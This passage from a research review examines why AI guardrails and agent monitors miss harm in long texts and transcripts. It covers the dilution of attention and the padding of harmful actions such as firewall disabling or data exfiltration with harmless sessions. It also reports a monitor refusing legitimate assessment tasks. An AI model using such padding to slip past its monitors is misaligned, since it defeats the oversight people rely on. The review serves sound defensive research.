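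Both studies found that judges catch harm well at the beginning of a text, but the studies disagree about the end, perhaps partly because their texts differ in length. A list of 1,500 tokens is about 1,100 words, and position had much less effect in *LongGuard* at around that length than in its longer texts. The tasks also differ. Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked for the numbers of all harmful sentences in ascending order, so a model that ends its answer too early will leave out the last ones, which can't happen when a guardrail gives one verdict on the whole text.

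The beginning of a text doesn't always have an advantage. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the question-answering test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally made the best use of the most recent text. In long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. Without testing the guardrail in use, an operator therefore can't assume that it will catch harmful content in any particular part of a text.

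### Does the first document do most of the damage?

She and colleagues found that a single retrieved document already flipped many verdicts and that further documents added only a few flips. They conclude that length is unlikely to be the main reason why guardrails are unstable. This seems to contradict *LongGuard*, where misses increase all the way to 32,768 words. The studies differ in several ways that resolve most of the conflict:

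| | She and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ghorbanpour and Fraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 to 10 documents, roughly 160 to 1,600 words | 256 to 32,768 words | 600 to 30,000 tokens |
| Share of the text that is harmful | About 9% to 1%, for a request of 15 words | 39% to 0.3%, for a needle of 100 words | 50% to 5% |
| Starting point | The request alone | A text that usually contains filler already | Single sentences |
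| Main measure | Flip rate | Unsafe recall | Recall and precision for single sentences |

The text lengths in the two studies hardly overlap. Ten documents come to about 1,600 words, but most of the decline in *LongGuard* occurs beyond 1,024 words. She and colleagues measured the effect of adding a first document and a little more text, while Chen and colleagues measured what happens as the text grows further.

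The needle's share of the input also falls most, in percentage points, when the first document is added. A 15-word request makes up 100% of the input on its own, about 9% with one 160-word document, and about 1% with ten. But the last nine documents still cut the share to about a ninth of what it was after the first, and the steady decline in *LongGuard* suggests that such relative reductions continue to matter.

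The measures also differ, and misses can rise even when the flip rate is stable. On harmful requests, the share of Llama Guard 4's flips that were negative, meaning new misses, rose from 55% with one document to 95% with ten. For Llama Guard 3, it rose from 50% to 75%.

Suppose that a guardrail flips 20% of its verdicts with either one document or ten, and that its flips split between "safe" and "unsafe" in the same shares as Llama Guard 4's. With one document, 11% of verdicts change to "safe" and 9% to "unsafe", so unsafe recall falls by only 2 points. With ten documents, 19% change to "safe" and 1% to "unsafe", so unsafe recall falls by 18 points even though the flip rate is the same.

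The choice of guardrails explains some of the remaining difference. Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive to the number of documents, while the two gpt-oss models were largely unaffected. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B showed the same contrast on the shorter *LongGuard* texts.

Position may also matter, because the requests in She and colleagues' study came at the very end of the message. In *LongGuard*, guardrails caught unsafe requests more often at the end than in the middle, at every length up to 16,384 words. Adding documents might have hurt detection more if the harmful request had been in the middle of them.

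## What happens when a monitor reads a long agent transcript?

The longest texts in *LongGuard* have roughly 44,000 tokens. A coding agent's transcript can be more than ten times as long.

Transcripts also differ from documents in that many actions are harmful or harmless depending on the rest of the session, while an abusive paragraph is abusive in any context. An agent that switches off a firewall may be sabotaging a server, or it may be doing what the user asked for two hours earlier. The monitor therefore often has to connect an action to a distant passage that permits or forbids it.

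*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an article from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. Ferrao and Kumar (2026), in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, instead trained monitors that read the messages and tool outputs but not the agent's private reasoning, because future models may not produce any reasoning that a monitor can read.

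Few tests use transcripts as long as real ones. *Classifier context rot* notes that earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely exceed 100,000 tokens, and Ferrao and Kumar timed their monitors on 96 transcripts that average 12,430 tokens. Researchers who want to study longer sessions therefore lengthen short ones, and their method can affect the results.

### Joining harmless sessions to a harmful one

In *Classifier context rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger joined a harmful agent session to harmless ones. The harmful session, from a set of test transcripts called MonitorBench, showed an agent maliciously disabling a firewall. They took the harmless sessions from an author's own use of Claude Code. In one version all the harmless text came before the harmful session, and in another it came both before and after.

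In a second test, the researchers took a harmless coding session and attached a harmful command, the "needle", to one of the commands the agent had issued. The needle either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or ran a script downloaded from one. These actions are more obvious than the ones in MonitorBench, and the clean and altered sessions differ only by the added command.

The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at several levels of reasoning effort. Their prompt began with a list of harms to look for, including sabotage, deception, weakened security and actions against the user's intentions. The question of whether the dialogue contained any of them came next, followed by the transcript. The prompt ended with guidance to be suspicious but balanced and a description of legitimate activities that the monitor should not flag. The answer had to begin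 with "true" or "false", so a model could reason only in its separate thinking stage, before answering.

Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. Without such a limit, a monitor could catch all the harm by flagging everything. The limit also reflects how operators use monitors. Ferrao and Kumar explain that when a monitor replaces human approval, every false alarm interrupts harmless work, and when people review the most suspicious actions, they have time for only a small share of them.

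However, the researchers did not measure the false positive rate precisely, and monitors with rates "below 2%" can differ widely. One that flags 1.8% of clean transcripts raises nine times as many false alarms as one that flags 0.2%, and it may catch more harm simply because it flags more readily. Even if a monitor raises no false alarms, a researcher needs about 150 clean transcripts to be 95% confident that its true rate is below 2%. Martin and Roger therefore trust comparisons of the same monitor at different lengths more than comparisons between monitors.

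### How much more the monitors missed

The three monitors missed MonitorBench's harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than in the original transcripts.

These ratios depend heavily on each monitor's miss rate on short transcripts. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a monitor whose misses increased thirtyfold must have missed no more than about 3% on short transcripts. A monitor that goes from missing 2% to missing 60% has a thirtyfold increase, while one that goes from 40% to 80% has only a twofold increase but ends up missing more. The ratio shows how far a test on short transcripts would underestimate misses on long ones, but it can't be used to pick the best monitor for long transcripts.

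Monitors also found the obvious commands in the needle test much harder to detect in long transcripts, and none caught all of them. This is in some ways more worrying than the first result. A monitor that misses a subtle action may have considered it and misjudged it, but these commands were hard to misjudge. The models also recognised such commands when the transcript stopped immediately after them, so they could tell that the commands were harmful.

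More reasoning usually reduced the misses, but a larger reasoning budget did not help GPT-5.4 when the harmless text came before a MonitorBench transcript. Opus 4.6 did not use its larger budget, so comparing its effort levels is less informative.

The experiment can't show whether the monitors became worse at separating harmful from harmless transcripts or merely became more lenient. More lenient monitors would also raise fewer false alarms, but false alarms were already so rare that a drop would be hard to notice. For example, a monitor might flag 2% of clean transcripts and catch 90% of harmful ones. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the added text lowers every score by the same amount so that the monitor catches only 50% of harmful transcripts, its false positive rate will fall to about 0.04%. In a sample of 100 clean transcripts, that means about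 two false alarms would fall to roughly zero. The monitors also gave one-word verdicts, so there were no scores to compare.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (September 2026) suggests that monitoring long agent runs is hard even without padding. Frontier models asked to find the first mistake in long runs did so in fewer than a third of them, and larger models did no better. But a mistake need not be harmful, and a monitor can correctly flag a transcript without identifying the step that went wrong. The result also doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the length of the runs.

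### Where in the transcript the monitors missed most

Martin and Roger placed the passage that monitors were supposed to catch at different points in the transcript. Monitors missed it most often when it was in the middle, and this effect was stronger for a monitor that answered without reasoning first.

The most severe result comes from MonitorBench transcripts with harmless sessions before and after the harmful one. With 500,000 tokens before and 100,000 after, a monitor without reasoning caught only 5% of the harmful actions. If it also flagged 2% of clean transcripts, the most that the calibration allowed, a flag would multiply the odds that a transcript was harmful by only 2.5. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also caught fewer harmful actions than in short transcripts, but its detection rate fell far less.

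In that arrangement, the harmful session begins about five sixths of the way through, so a late position doesn't seem to help much if a long stretch of text follows. The needle test is consistent with this, since the models recognised the obvious commands when nothing came after them. However, monitors missed more of the subtler actions in MonitorBench even when harmless text was added only at the front.

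The pattern resembles the average result in *LongGuard*, where guardrails caught more at the two ends of a text than in between, but these transcripts are more than ten times as long and the models are much more capable. When a monitor checks a session that is still running, an action near the end of the transcript at one check will be in the middle at a later one. The same monitor could therefore flag a command soon after the agent issues it but miss it when reading the finished session.

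The test's design limits how far the results apply. The harmful actions all fell within a short section of the transcript, so the study doesn't measure how well monitors detect violations that only become visible over many steps. The padding came from one person's work, and joining it to MonitorBench transcripts made the user and task change abruptly. Real sessions change more gradually, which could make a harmful action either easier or harder to notice.

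### Growing suspicion of harmless transcripts

In a 2026 workshop paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Yang and colleagues reported the opposite error. Their monitors judged harmless agents to be more suspicious as transcripts grew longer.

The transcripts come from a banking task in SHADE-Arena, a collection of tests for monitors. An agent reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes each friend, then pays them. The original transcripts are typically 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long. The researchers rearranged steps whose order didn't matter and inserted extra searches of emails and files. This gave them transcripts in six length bands, from under 10,000 tokens to more than 50,000.

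They tested four kinds of violation: a payment detail that did not match the user's request, a payment to the wrong person, a pattern visible only across several payments, and a payment that broke a restriction set by the user. They placed the violation at the beginning, middle or end of the transcript. Each combination of length band and position had 20 transcripts, with harmless counterparts made by removing or reversing the violation.

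Seven Claude models served as monitors: Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Sonnet 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and Opus 4 and 4.5. Each read the whole transcript and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 5. For Sonnet 4.5, the model the paper examines most closely, the suspicion gap was reasonable in shorter transcripts but almost disappeared above 50,000 tokens. According to the paper's abstract, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher scores than malicious ones above 30,000 tokens.

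However, small differences between the two means are uncertain. If scores typically vary by one point around their mean, the difference between two independent groups of 20 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points. Matching each malicious transcript with a harmless counterpart may reduce this somewhat. A gap that falls from two points to zero is therefore clear evidence of a change, but a gap of minus 0.2 doesn't show that the monitor ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

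Length also doesn't explain all of the poor results. The gap collapsed with length for the mismatched details and the patterns across several payments. But for payments to the wrong person and broken restrictions, Sonnet 4.5 separated the transcripts poorly even when they were short, so added length could do little further harm.

Sometimes the monitor gave no usable score. When the violation was a pattern across several payments, Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any transcript of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it treated the task as a request to help with money laundering. It refused 80% and 87% of the transcripts in the two longest length bands. The added length did not cause these refusals, which were most common in the shorter transcripts. A refusal at least shows the operator that something has gone wrong, as an unreadable answer from a guardrail does.

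The way the researchers lengthened the transcripts matters too. The table shows what share of the tokens belonged to inserted events:

| Kind of violation | 20,000–30,000 tokens | 30,000–40,000 tokens | More than 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched payment detail | 10% | 47% | 58% |
| Payment to the wrong person | 2% | 47% | 53% |
| Pattern across several payments | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Broken restriction | 36% | 48% | 53% |

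For three of the four kinds, inserted searches make up about half of the text as soon as the transcript exceeds 30,000 tokens, which is also where the reversal starts, according to the abstract. For the mismatched details and the payments to the wrong person, the share of inserted searches jumps at that point. The longer transcripts therefore differ in more than length, because the agent spends much more of its time searching and uses tools that it did not use in the original session.

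Whether the filler is really irrelevant is debatable, because an agent that has to settle a few debts but keeps searching through unrelated files may reasonably seem a little odd. Still, the monitor should have ignored the searches, because under its prompt, access to information is never suspicious in itself, even if the information seems irrelevant. A person who reviewed a sample also confirmed that the additions had not changed which transcripts were safe.

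Odd searches can't explain everything, because the gap also collapsed for the patterns across several payments, where inserted events made up at most about a tenth of the text. Those transcripts must be long for another reason, perhaps because the original sessions contained longer emails or files. They are the best evidence in the study that monitors do worse on long transcripts even when the agent's behaviour looks much the same.

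### A falling average that described no monitor

Averaging over several monitors can hide the failure of a few. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell that an AI service had given one customer another customer's data. In each session, a user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives one.

Xu built the sessions so that a single transcript could never reveal a leak, because the wrong address looked as plausible as the right one. To make the task solvable, Xu also gave the monitors a second run of the same request, with different data for the other customer. Xu told them to block the session if the stated detail differed between the two runs and to approve it otherwise. A simple text comparison would be enough to apply this rule.

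Xu tested the effect of length by turning the sessions into agent transcripts with 2 to 64 turns of tool calls and results. The assistant stated the decisive detail halfway through and then continued working. Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean sessions approved. A monitor scores 50% if it guesses or if it blocks everything.

With only one transcript, the monitors' average score stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. This doesn't show robustness, because the task was impossible and the scores could not fall further.

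With both runs and the rule, the average over seven monitors declined smoothly as the sessions grew, but no single monitor followed that pattern. Five were steady or improved by up to 9 points, while Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.2 lost up to 39 points, going from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones. If two of seven monitors lose 39 points each and the others don't change, the average falls by only 11 points, which looks like a mild weakness that all seven share.

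Nothing in the two monitors' results on short sessions predicted the collapse, just as Qwen3Guard-Gen's results on short texts had not predicted its own.

The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-Chat. All seven are older than the monitors in Martin and Roger's study, and they gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning. The sessions were synthetic. Comparing one detail in two texts is also a narrower task than looking for any harmful action in a single text. Balanced accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so the reported losses don't show whether the two failing monitors approved or blocked too much.

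### Why does one study find misses and another suspicion?

The studies by Martin and Roger and by Yang and colleagues seem to disagree about the direction of the error. They differ in almost every respect that could affect it:

| | Martin and Roger | Yang and colleagues | Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2026 | 2026 workshop | September 2026 |
| Monitors | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Seven Claude models, from 3.5 to 4.5 | Seven models, including GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 |
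| Length | Up to 800,000 tokens of added text | Under 10,000 to more than 50,000 tokens | 2 to 64 turns |
| Added text | Harmless coding sessions | Extra searches of emails and files | Further tool calls and results |
| Answer | True or false | Score from 1 to 5 | Approve or block |
| False alarms | Prompt adjusted to keep them below 2% | No threshold; mean scores compared | Counted equally with misses |
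| Result on long transcripts | More misses | Suspicion gap close to zero | Two of seven monitors close to chance |

Much of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Martin and Roger counted verdicts from monitors that they had tuned to raise few false alarms, while Yang and colleagues compared mean scores. The same monitor can produce both results. In this invented example, an operator flags every transcript with a score of 4 or 5:

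| 100 transcripts of each type | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, harmless | 60 | 30 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1% |
| Short, malicious | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 4.2 | 90% |
| Long, harmless | 0 | 10 | 89 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 | 1% |
| Long, malicious | 0 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 5% |

The monitor gives nearly every long transcript a score of 3. Comparing mean scores shows that suspicion of harmless transcripts has almost doubled and the suspicion gap has vanished. Counting verdicts shows that misses have risen from 10% to 95% while false alarms have stayed the same. Both descriptions are correct, and both result from the monitor no longer distinguishing the two types of transcript.

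If the operator flagged scores of 3 and above instead, the long transcripts would produce hardly any misses but many false alarms. The threshold therefore determines which error the operator sees. The example doesn't prove that this happened in the two studies, because Martin and Roger's monitors gave no scores, and the malicious transcripts in the other study may not have scored near the middle of the scale.

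The monitors' instructions also differed. Martin and Roger's prompt described legitimate activities that the monitor should leave alone, and they revised it until false alarms were rare. In the other study, the researchers told the monitor that the user was relying on it to catch any attempt at harm, and that behaviour might be concerning even if no rule prohibited it. Their prompt leaves more room for vague suspicion, and they did not tune it to a particular false positive rate.

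The scale itself may add to the confusion, because a score from 1 to 5 can express either how sure the monitor is that something is wrong or how bad it would be. A monitor that is certain of a trivial violation and one that is unsure about a serious one might both answer 3. Ferrao and Kumar suspect that mixing the two makes scores less useful. In November 2026, they reported a test with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that they had not yet trained as a monitor. They used a version of ROC-AUC that counts only false positive rates up to 20%, where 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.698 when they used the probability of its yes/no answer, but only 0.486 when it gave a whole number from 0 to 10.

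The two studies also differ in what the monitor has to find. In the coding transcripts, it has to find the harmful command. If it overlooks that command, the rest looks like ordinary work and it answers "false", which is a miss. In the banking transcripts, it may have to find the instruction or file that makes a payment legitimate. If it fails to connect the payment with that text, even a correct payment looks suspicious because there is no clear reason for it. The same weakness in using distant text would then cause misses in the coding study and suspicion in the banking study.

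This explanation fits Yang and colleagues' interpretation that models fall back on high suspicion or refusal when they lose track of events in a long transcript. It also fits the case of "job abc123", where Anthropic's monitor lacked the tool result it needed. But nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would need to move the permission and the harmful action separately in transcripts of equal length.

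A monitor is also more likely to find something odd in a long transcript. If each harmless action has a 0.1% chance of looking suspicious, a transcript with 100 actions contains at least one such action about 10% of the time, and a transcript with 1,000 actions about 63% of the time. A monitor that bases its score on the most suspicious action it finds will therefore rate longer transcripts as more suspicious on average, even if it judges each action equally well. Adjusting the prompt, as Martin and Roger did, can keep harmless actions from causing alarms, but it may also make the monitor more likely to excuse a harmful one.

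The content of the filler probably matters too. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (November 2026) tested this with a simple retrieval task in which a model had to find the value belonging to a certain key. The inputs ranged from 512 to 32,000 tokens, and the researchers filled the same positions with either neutral text or statements in the same format as the correct one. At equal length, a single statement that gave the key a different value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110.

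The guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested likewise caught more unsafe needles in program code than in chatbot conversations, though the samples were small. Harmless coding sessions contain many commands that resemble a harmful one, while the extra searches in the banking transcripts resemble the agent's normal steps. Neither monitoring study tried the other's filler, so it is unknown how much the type of filler affects monitors.

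Finally, the two studies share no models, and their transcript lengths hardly overlap. The banking transcripts show a problem at around 50,000 tokens in Claude models from 2025, while the most striking results with coding transcripts come from newer models at 600,000 tokens or more. Monitors might become more suspicious at moderate lengths and miss more at much greater ones, or newer models might fail in a different way from older ones. Good results on current benchmarks don't settle which explanation is right. Ferrao and Kumar's larger monitor averaged 0.951 out of 1 on six collections of agent transcripts in November 2026, but that average doesn't show how the monitor's errors change with length.

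## Why does irrelevant text move the verdict?

The leading explanation for why judges miss harmful passages in long texts is dilution, in which harmless text takes up attention that would otherwise go to the harmful passage. Attention is how a language model combines information from different parts of its input.

### How attention gets diluted

A language model processes its input in layers. In each layer, every token draws information from itself and from the tokens before it. The model scores each of those tokens for relevance, converts the scores into positive weights, and divides each weight by the total so that the shares add up to 100%. If one token has the score *s* and the others have scores *sⱼ*, the first token's share is:

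Share = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + Σ*ⱼ* exp(*sⱼ*))

Units called attention heads do this calculation in parallel, each scoring the tokens in its own way. Meta based Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

Attention shares must add up to 100%, so every extra token slightly reduces the others' shares, even if its own score is low. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a needle has 50 tokens and a head gives each of them 20 times the weight of a filler token. The needle's total weight is then 50 × 20 = 1,000 times that of one filler token.

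With 200 filler tokens: 1,000 / (1,000 + 200) = 83%

With 32,000 filler tokens: 1,000 / (1,000 + 32,000) = 3%

The head still gives needle tokens more weight than filler tokens by the same ratio as before, but almost all of its output now comes from filler. For the needle's share to stay at 83% in the longer text, each needle token would need 3,200 times the weight of a filler token.

### Measurements inside six guardrails

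Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in six open guardrails with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured attention at the last token of the input, where the model computes its verdict, and averaged it over all heads and layers. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the harmful needle's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guardrail, while the filler's share grew. When copies of the needle filled the whole text, their share rose with length, so length alone does not draw attention away from harmful content.

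The researchers also measured the margin, which is the model's output score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". On unsafe texts, adding filler shrank the average margin in all six guardrails. In several of them, many margins fell below zero, where the verdict becomes "safe". When needles were repeated, the margins did not generally decline.

The toy calculation gives a 27-fold fall, much larger than the measured one. One likely reason is that the real input also contains a template of instructions and formatting, which takes a large share of attention at any length. If the template had a total weight of 10,000 in the toy calculation, the needle's share would fall from 8.9% to 2.3%, a factor of 3.8. The average also includes heads that favour the needle to very different degrees. In a head that gives needle tokens 3,200 times the weight of filler, attention to the needle would fall by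 only about a sixth.

Attention, margin and recall fell together. Each correlation below covers 48 data points, one for each guardrail at each of eight lengths:

| | Correlation | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the needle and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and unsafe recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention on the needle and unsafe recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Controlling for length matters because any two quantities that fall as texts grow will correlate. The remaining correlations are substantial, but they don't prove that lost attention causes the misses. Some other difference between the guardrails could affect both attention and misses, and eight measurements of the same guardrail are not independent. Chen and colleagues call the result consistent with their explanation, but not strict proof of causation.

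### A few heads do most of the reading

In each guardrail, the 5% of heads with the most attention on the needle accounted for 28% to 52% of the total. The heads that most consistently favoured the needle over the filler were mostly 40% to 70% of the way through the layers. Safety training did not create them, since the general models behind the guardrails favour largely the same heads, but it made these heads respond more strongly. The table shows how much attention the top 5% of heads gave the needle at 32,768 words:

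| | General model | Guardrail | Guardrail's unsafe recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 5.7% | 14.7% | 50.3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 3.1% | 13.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 3.6% | 10.9% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.8% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 25.1% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 16.9% |

The three guardrails that gave the needle the most attention also caught the most unsafe texts. But Llama Guard 3 gave the needle more than twice as much attention as either Nemotron model and caught fewer unsafe texts, so attention isn't the only factor in detection.

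### What the interventions prove

To test for causation, Chen and colleagues changed what the guardrails could read in texts of 8,192 to 32,768 words. The guardrails caught 47.8% of unsafe texts when they could read the whole text, and 70.2% when they could read only the needle and the template. They flagged 24.0% when they could read only an equal amount of random filler.

The filler therefore causes misses. The researchers also conclude that the recovery comes from keeping the harmful passage and not from shortening the text, but the filler condition can't show this. With the harmful passage hidden, "safe" is usually the right answer, so any explanation would predict few "unsafe" verdicts. Hiding the filler also removes anything it might have suggested about the message, so the recovery can't distinguish dilution from an effect of the filler's content.

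In the other intervention, the researchers took the 5% of attention heads that most consistently favoured the needle and multiplied the last token's attention to the needle by 2, 4 or 8. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change to randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

This is the best causal evidence that attention on the needle affects the verdict, but the effect is small. Increasing that attention eightfold raises a 10% share to 47% after rescaling, which more than offsets a typical loss. Yet recall improved by only 6.4 points, compared with 22 when the filler was hidden. Much of the damage must therefore happen elsewhere, perhaps in other heads or at earlier tokens, before information reaches the last token.

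### Competition for attention

In the retrieval task of *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, dilution depended on the kind of filler, not just its length. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters found the right value 96% to 100% of the time among up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. When the filler was instead made up of statements in the same format as the right one, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

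Across five small models and 126,473 trials, attention on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the added text hurt performance, while length explained 2% to 8%. The Qwen model performed well until that statement's share of attention fell to about 35%, then got worse quickly. A similar threshold in guardrails could explain why some seem stable up to a certain length and then collapse. But this evidence is also correlational, because the study did not change attention directly.

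Neutral text may impair a guardrail more than a model answering a retrieval question, because the guardrail's task is less specific. A retrieval question names the item to find, so the model can look for a matching word. A guardrail has to find anything forbidden, and each harmless passage is also some evidence that the whole message is harmless.

The same study casts doubt on some of the evidence that length does harm by itself. Du and colleagues had found that performance fell even when the filler was hidden from the models. In the retrieval task, hidden filler lowered the score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler did not lower it when left visible. Hiding text leaves a long gap between positions, which doesn't occur in training, so the gap may have caused the loss. Length may still matter for other tasks, since visible blank spaces lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on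 multiple-choice questions from 59% to 36%.

### Does harmless prose make a message look safe?

She and colleagues suggest two other reasons why encyclopaedia passages push verdicts towards "safe". Guardrails may associate informative prose with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when a more complicated input makes them uncertain. Either would explain both the extra misses and the drop in false alarms. Dilution would too, because it would also weaken the effect of alarming words in harmless requests, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

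The kind of irrelevant text matters as well as the amount. When Chen and colleagues put the same needles in other fillers, keeping their share of the words constant, F1 averaged 0.68 in program code, 0.57 in the Chinese Wikipedia and 0.47 in chatbot conversations.

Guardrails may associate many kinds of ordinary harmless text with "safe", not encyclopaedic prose in particular. In the main benchmark, which used a different sample of needles, F1 with the English Wikipedia was 0.65, well above the result for conversations. Such an association would also fit the finding that random passages usually caused more misses than passages related to the needle. Chen and colleagues suggest that related passages keep the risky topic active in the model. If similarity to the needle were all that mattered, related passages should have competed more strongly for attention and caused more misses.

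### Training on short texts

Chen and colleagues also point out that developers train and test guardrails almost entirely on short texts. The harmful part usually makes up much of a short text, so a guardrail could learn to judge the overall impression and still score well. AprielGuard's good results after training on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens fit this explanation, but nobody has compared otherwise identical guardrails trained on short and long texts.

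*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers trained probes on the activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probe designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

Some of these probes average their scores over all tokens, so a long text dilutes the high scores of a harmful passage. If ten tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a text of 100 tokens but only 0.005 in one of 10,000. The highest score is 5 in both texts. A new design that used the highest scores worked better on long prompts, even though it was not trained on any. But Kramár and colleagues report that probes with attention-weighted averages raise too many false alarms on long texts. Training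 on short texts can therefore cause both misses and false alarms, whereas dilution should mainly cause misses.

### Copying words from the context

Language models also tend to repeat words that appeared earlier in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. When the single word "Asia" came before "Greece is located on the continent of", Llama 3.1 8B became more likely to answer "Asia". Even an unrelated, randomly chosen word was more likely to come next after appearing just once. The probability of such a word is usually very low at first, but it can rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

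The researchers tested the mechanism causally by switching off parts of the model. For questions about capital cities, they found that 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads produced most of the effect. A misleading context raised the wrong answer's average rank among possible next words from 1,757 to 38. With those heads switched off, the context raised it only to 1,290. Switching them off hardly changed the model's other abilities.

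Larger models aren't necessarily less prone to copying. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested older open models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. False statements influenced the largest model about a quarter as much as they did the smallest, but random words influenced it more than twice as much.

Copying could affect a safety verdict if the added text contained the word "safe" or "unsafe". A remark about safety might contain one of these words, but most encyclopaedia passages would not, and a guardrail's instructions usually contain both already. Niu and colleagues tested models only on completing facts. They found that different types of question relied on different heads, so their results don't show which heads, if any, would copy a verdict.

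### Instability that grows during training

Zhang and colleagues measured when in training the sensitivity appears. They tested published intermediate versions of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, on multiple-choice questions with 1,000 tokens of irrelevant context. Instability emerged gradually during pretraining, as the model became more accurate. It rose substantially when the developers trained the model on example answers, and again when they trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones.

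These later stages are called post-training. Two other models also became less stable after it:

| | Accuracy without context | Instability | Worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before post-training | 72.5% | 3.7 points | 13.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after | 73.8% | 6.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Gemma 4 12B, before post-training | 58.5% | 6.7 points | 24.5 points |
| Gemma 4 12B, after | 78.5% | 8.4 points | 40.7 points |

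Gemma also became much more accurate, which left more room for its accuracy to drop on its worst questions. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, so this can't explain Qwen's increase. The mix of training data may matter too. Of three OLMo-3 versions trained from the same checkpoint, the one trained on question answering became less stable than the one trained on mathematics and code, and the one trained on a more balanced mix was the least stable. Zhang and colleagues describe this comparison as observational.

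Post-training also changed which questions the context affected. For Gemma, the effects of context before and after post-training had a correlation of 0.01. Many guardrails are chat models with further training, so a guardrail may have different weak points from the model it came from. Nobody has measured whether safety training makes verdicts less stable.

### One document or ten meaningless tokens

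Dilution is least convincing as an explanation when the added text is very short. In the toy calculation, ten filler tokens would leave the needle with 99% of the attention, yet ten tokens of pseudo-words measurably changed answers in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Copying doesn't explain this well either, because, as the researchers point out, pseudo-words barely overlap with the question or the answer.

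A more plausible explanation is that any addition slightly changes the model's internal calculations, which tips some close decisions. The model's uncertainty only modestly predicted how much its answers changed, so close decisions can't be the whole explanation. Short and long additions may also work differently, since ten tokens and 10,000 tokens mostly affected different questions. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open.

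A single retrieved document, at about 200 tokens, is an intermediate case. It would leave the 50-token needle with 83% of the attention and a 15-word request with about two thirds, which might be enough to change a close verdict. But if dilution changed close verdicts at random, they should flip in both directions, and flips on harmful requests went mainly towards "safe". An association between harmless text and safety fits this better, perhaps together with some dilution and the effect of the RAG template.

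The cause may also differ between guardrails. When She and colleagues replaced related passages in requests with random ones, Llama Guard 3 and the two gpt-oss models flipped fewer verdicts, but Llama Guard 4 flipped more. Researchers could distinguish the explanations by adding equally long passages of fiction, code and encyclopaedic prose to the same requests and measuring the attention and the margin.

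### What nobody has tested on large closed models

The attention measurements come from guardrails with at most 8 billion parameters and texts of up to about 44,000 tokens. The copying experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat this work on models such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, because it requires access to the models' internal calculations. The Gemini study had that access, but it tested probes rather than the attention behind Gemini's own verdicts.

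The only evidence about why monitors missed more harmful actions in transcripts of 800,000 tokens comes from their behaviour. They recognised obvious commands when the transcript stopped right after them, which fits dilution of attention but also fits training on short texts. Monitors that reason before answering can also restate a suspicious command in their reasoning, which brings it close to the verdict. An analysis of attention at the last token of the input would not capture this.

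## What makes verdicts steadier, and at what cost?

An operator can reword a judge's instructions, let it reason longer, give it less text at a time or change the model itself. Several of these remedies help judges catch much of the harm they would otherwise miss, but some of the most effective also cause more false alarms, and most of the remedies have failed in at least one test.

### Changing the instructions

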